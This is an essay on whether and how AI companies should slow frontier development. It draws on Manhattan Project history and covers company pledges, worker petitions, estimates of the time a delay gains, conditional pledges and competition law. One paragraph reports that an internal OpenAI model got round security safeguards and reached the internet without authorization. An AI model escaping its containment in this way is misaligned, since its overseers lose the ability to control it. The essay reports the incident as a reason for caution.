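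The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he left Los Alamos when he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its attempt. Historians usually name him as the only scientist who quit the project on grounds of conscience. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure couldn't influence them, and the work continued. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that many of them had stayed because they were curious about the science, some because they hoped the bomb would save American lives, and a few because they worried about their careers.

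None of these protests stopped the bombing, but the protesters had more influence later. Scientists from Chicago and elsewhere lobbied Congress after the war and helped put American atomic energy under civilian control in 1946. In 1957 Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control in private. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

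Timing was a large part of the problem. Szilard finished his petition the day after the Trinity test, when the government had already spent most of $2 billion on the bomb. The fear of a German bomb had lapsed for Rotblat's colleagues as well as for him, but few of them seem to have decided in advance what would make them stop. Franck had at least secured the promise of a hearing before he joined, when the project still needed to recruit him.

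### The AI companies' record

| Date | What people said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI, and help it | It was still competing with its rivals in late 2026 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone if safety fell behind | It kept training new models |
| June 2026 | Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads | It promised to organize talks about a joint slowdown |
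| July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI workers called for the ability to pace development | Signing committed nobody to slow down |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon said AI companies were "gambling with our lives" | Coxon resigned from Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Amodei and Altman called for slower development | OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 2026 | Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible, and would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones | It delayed its next model and moved staff to safety work |

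OpenAI's charter includes a promise to help a rival, which it suggests might apply once the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But the rival must also be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". OpenAI would decide whether a rival met those conditions, and companies seldom view their competitors that favorably.

According to Quartz, Anthropic blamed its February change on a regulatory climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution. The June argument came in a post by Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. They wanted several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. Clark told CNN that his position was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. The comparison makes the choice sound more limited than it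 was, because a company can always slow its own work, though Anthropic had no way to make its competitors slow down too.

The July statement was also about gaining the ability to slow AI development, and people with very different views could sign it. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. One Anthropic manager called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. A Google scientist thought that slowing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because any attempt to slow it would be better planned before a crisis.

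Amodei signed too, so the statement put little pressure on him, but it may still have helped make an agreement possible. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, commented that coordination could start once people at every company, and in both China and the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. Szilard, by contrast, wrote his petition to influence a single decision by one man, so it was no longer useful after that man had decided.

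Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the September appeals a rare moment of agreement among the major companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Amodei wanted common limits on the pace of AI, which required cooperation across the industry. David Sacks replied that the companies were already free to slow down. He was right that each could delay its own models without anyone's permission, and OpenAI soon did.

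OpenAI delayed training after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without authorization, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted OpenAI's safety chief as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. This is the clearest case in the record of a company shelving a product because of safety tests. But OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a new model.

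Anthropic's November delay had no such trigger. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to allow time to protect the model's weights (the files a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to alignment and related projects. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, though they too were describing future rules.

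### How much time a delay buys

Amodei's case for pacing depends on what researchers could do with an extra year or two, now that they can study models capable of deception, cheating and cyberattacks.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated how much time Anthropic's steps would gain. The last column below applies an invented assumption from the discussion of replacements, that a year's delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% and that the benefit grows in proportion to the length of the delay.

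| Step | Lifland's median estimate of the delay | Fall in risk if a year is worth 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days | Less than 0.1 points |
| Waiting 14 days after each new frontier model | About 4 weeks | About 0.8 points |
| Waiting 60–90 days after each | About 3.5–5 months | About 3–4 points |

The first row covers the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and the other two cover AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland expects the waits to delay fully automated AI research by less, about two weeks and two months respectively. A six-week delay gains only days because research continues during the wait, so the later run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that gain and stresses that the other figures are very uncertain.

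*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since Amodei is describing how much the delay hurts Anthropic and Lifland is describing how much it helps the world.

A delay at one company also gains the world time only until a rival catches up. If a rival is two weeks behind, a four-week delay gains two weeks at most. But the table leaves out the work of the 100 people Anthropic moved, and a year of their alignment research could easily matter more than three days.

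Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer to slow down was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

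### Slowing before anyone else does

Scott Alexander also hopes for an international pause, but he argues against stopping unilaterally. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks a joint pause would be best but probably won't happen. If it doesn't, and the companies most worried about safety have all stopped anyway, he expects less worried companies to build superintelligence.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply to critics, which ranks a pause by everyone first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. Alexander accepts that those companies might fail to agree. His fallback is for the worried companies to get as far ahead as possible, stop just before AI becomes too dangerous, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up.

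One of the critics, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this fallback amounts to the same thing as cruder calls for the good side to win. People in most conflicts think they are the good side, so we should judge a strategy by what happens when everyone uses it. If three companies all race to build a lead that they can later use to work on safety, they may end up level, with no lead to use. The plan also requires a company to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping, so the company, like Professor Procrastinate, may not follow through.

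Häggström goes further, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever rivals do. This seems right if the delay does no harm. But a company might reasonably fear that its delay would let someone reckless take the lead, and in that case the principle alone doesn't settle what it should do.

Irving's limited pause avoids much of the dispute, because the company would resume training if nobody followed. The company could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which would be much easier than arranging one definition for the whole industry. It could move researchers to alignment or to improving products instead of dismissing them.

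### Making a conditional pledge that can work

A conditional pledge is a promise to slow down if certain rivals do. It protects a company from slowing down alone, but its wording can determine whether anyone slows down at all. If each company in the three-company model promises, "We will pace once both rivals have started pacing," all three wait for the others and the risk stays at 20%. If each instead promises, "We will pace from 1 March if both rivals sign this same promise by then," they all pace once all three have signed, and the risk falls to 2%.

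If an agreement to slow down takes effect only when everyone joins, the least willing participant decides for the rest. If each of five rivals has an independent 70% chance of agreeing, there is only a 17% chance that all five will, but an 84% chance that at least three will. In the three-company model, two companies that slow down together cut the risk from 20% to 10% even if the third keeps racing.

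A Meta engineer who signed the July statement suggested copying the treaty that protects the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. To take effect, that treaty needed only eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it restricted.

Irving doubts that conditional pauses are always easier to agree to than unilateral ones. A company agreeing to a conditional pause has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' strategies, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A signature or a new law is a better trigger than a judgement that rivals have "slowed down enough".

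**Verification.** Anthropic warned in its June post that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that a company that cheated on a pause might take the lead. False alarms could also end a pause. Suppose a company checks two rivals every month, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting that the rival is cheating. The chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 71%, so a company that resumed training at the first suspicion would probably end the pause even if nobody had cheated. The agreement needs some way to investigate suspicions before anyone resumes training, perhaps through embedded evaluators.

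**Competition law.** Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Rivals who agree to produce less usually break it, and good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers who had agreed not to compete on price argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

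Even a public offer to cooperate can cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of inviting a rival to collude. Its chief executive had told analysts on a public call that Valassis would end a price war if the rival cooperated. A cautious lawyer would notice the resemblance to a pledge about AI safety, although such a pledge is very different from one about coupon prices.

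Companies still have lawful options. Each can slow down alone, as Sacks said, and American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for legislation. If Congress required every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, the companies would be obeying a law, not making an agreement with each other. Competition law may therefore excuse a company for not signing a private agreement, but not for failing to ask for a public rule. An administration that wants the companies to slow down voluntarily could also tell them which agreements it would allow.

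A conditional pledge becomes an excuse when the company that made it doesn't expect the condition to be met and does nothing to change that. Suppose a company promises to pace if both rivals do, and privately puts the chance of that at 5%. If pacing alongside both rivals would lower the risk by 18 points, the pledge lowers the expected risk by 5% of that, or 0.9 points. Pacing alone would lower it by 2 points. Outsiders can ask the company to publish its estimate of that chance and to say what it will do if a deadline passes without an agreement. They should be suspicious if the company keeps adding rivals to the condition or opposes the inspections it requires.

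Anthropic has promised to stop if it ceases to believe that safe AI is possible, whatever its rivals do. But the promise takes effect only if Anthropic gives up the belief that justifies its business.

### A checklist for an executive

1. What will the company do if nobody follows?
2. How much time will each step gain, and who will use that time for what?
3. Which rivals must agree to the larger steps, by what date, and what evidence would be enough?
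4. Is the company taking the largest step that makes sense without them?
5. Has it asked for the law that would bind everyone, including itself?
6. Who outside the company can say that a condition for slowing or stopping has been met?

Anthropic's November steps do well on the first question because the company delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else. They do fairly well on the second because the company said what work the delay was for and assigned people to it, though the published estimates of the time gained are Lifland's.

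Anthropic is weakest on the third and fourth tests. It will adopt the longer wait if a law requires it, but that condition has no deadline, and a deal among a few leading companies would not meet it. Calling the 14-day wait an experiment is reasonable for a first attempt, but if it goes smoothly, Anthropic will find it hard to explain why the second shouldn't be longer. Anthropic passes the fifth test because Amodei has outlined a law that would bind his own company. On the sixth, embedded evaluators can report what they find, but Anthropic alone decides whether it still believes safe AI is possible.

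### A checklist for an employee

1. What made it right to join, and is it still true?
2. How long would the company take to replace you, and would your replacement be less careful?
3. Have you asked someone with the power to act for something specific?
4. What does your contract let you say now, and what could you say after leaving?
5. If you leave, will you join a rival and speed it up instead?
6. What would make you leave, and have you told someone who will remind you?

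Rotblat would have passed the first and last of these but failed the fourth, because he agreed to leave quietly. Coxon, by contrast, signed the July statement while at Anthropic, resigned less than two months later, and gave a public warning that reached the national press within days. Speaking out before leaving also answers part of Umoh's worry that people who leave late may be looking for absolution, although Coxon had by then worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

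Coxon's resignation is unlikely to have slowed a company that size much, so most of its value must lie in the warning. "Gambling with our lives" got attention, but an official who agreed would still need to know which practice to forbid. Amodei published his call to slow down within days of the resignation, but he had already signed the same statement in July, so Coxon should not get much credit for changing Amodei's mind.
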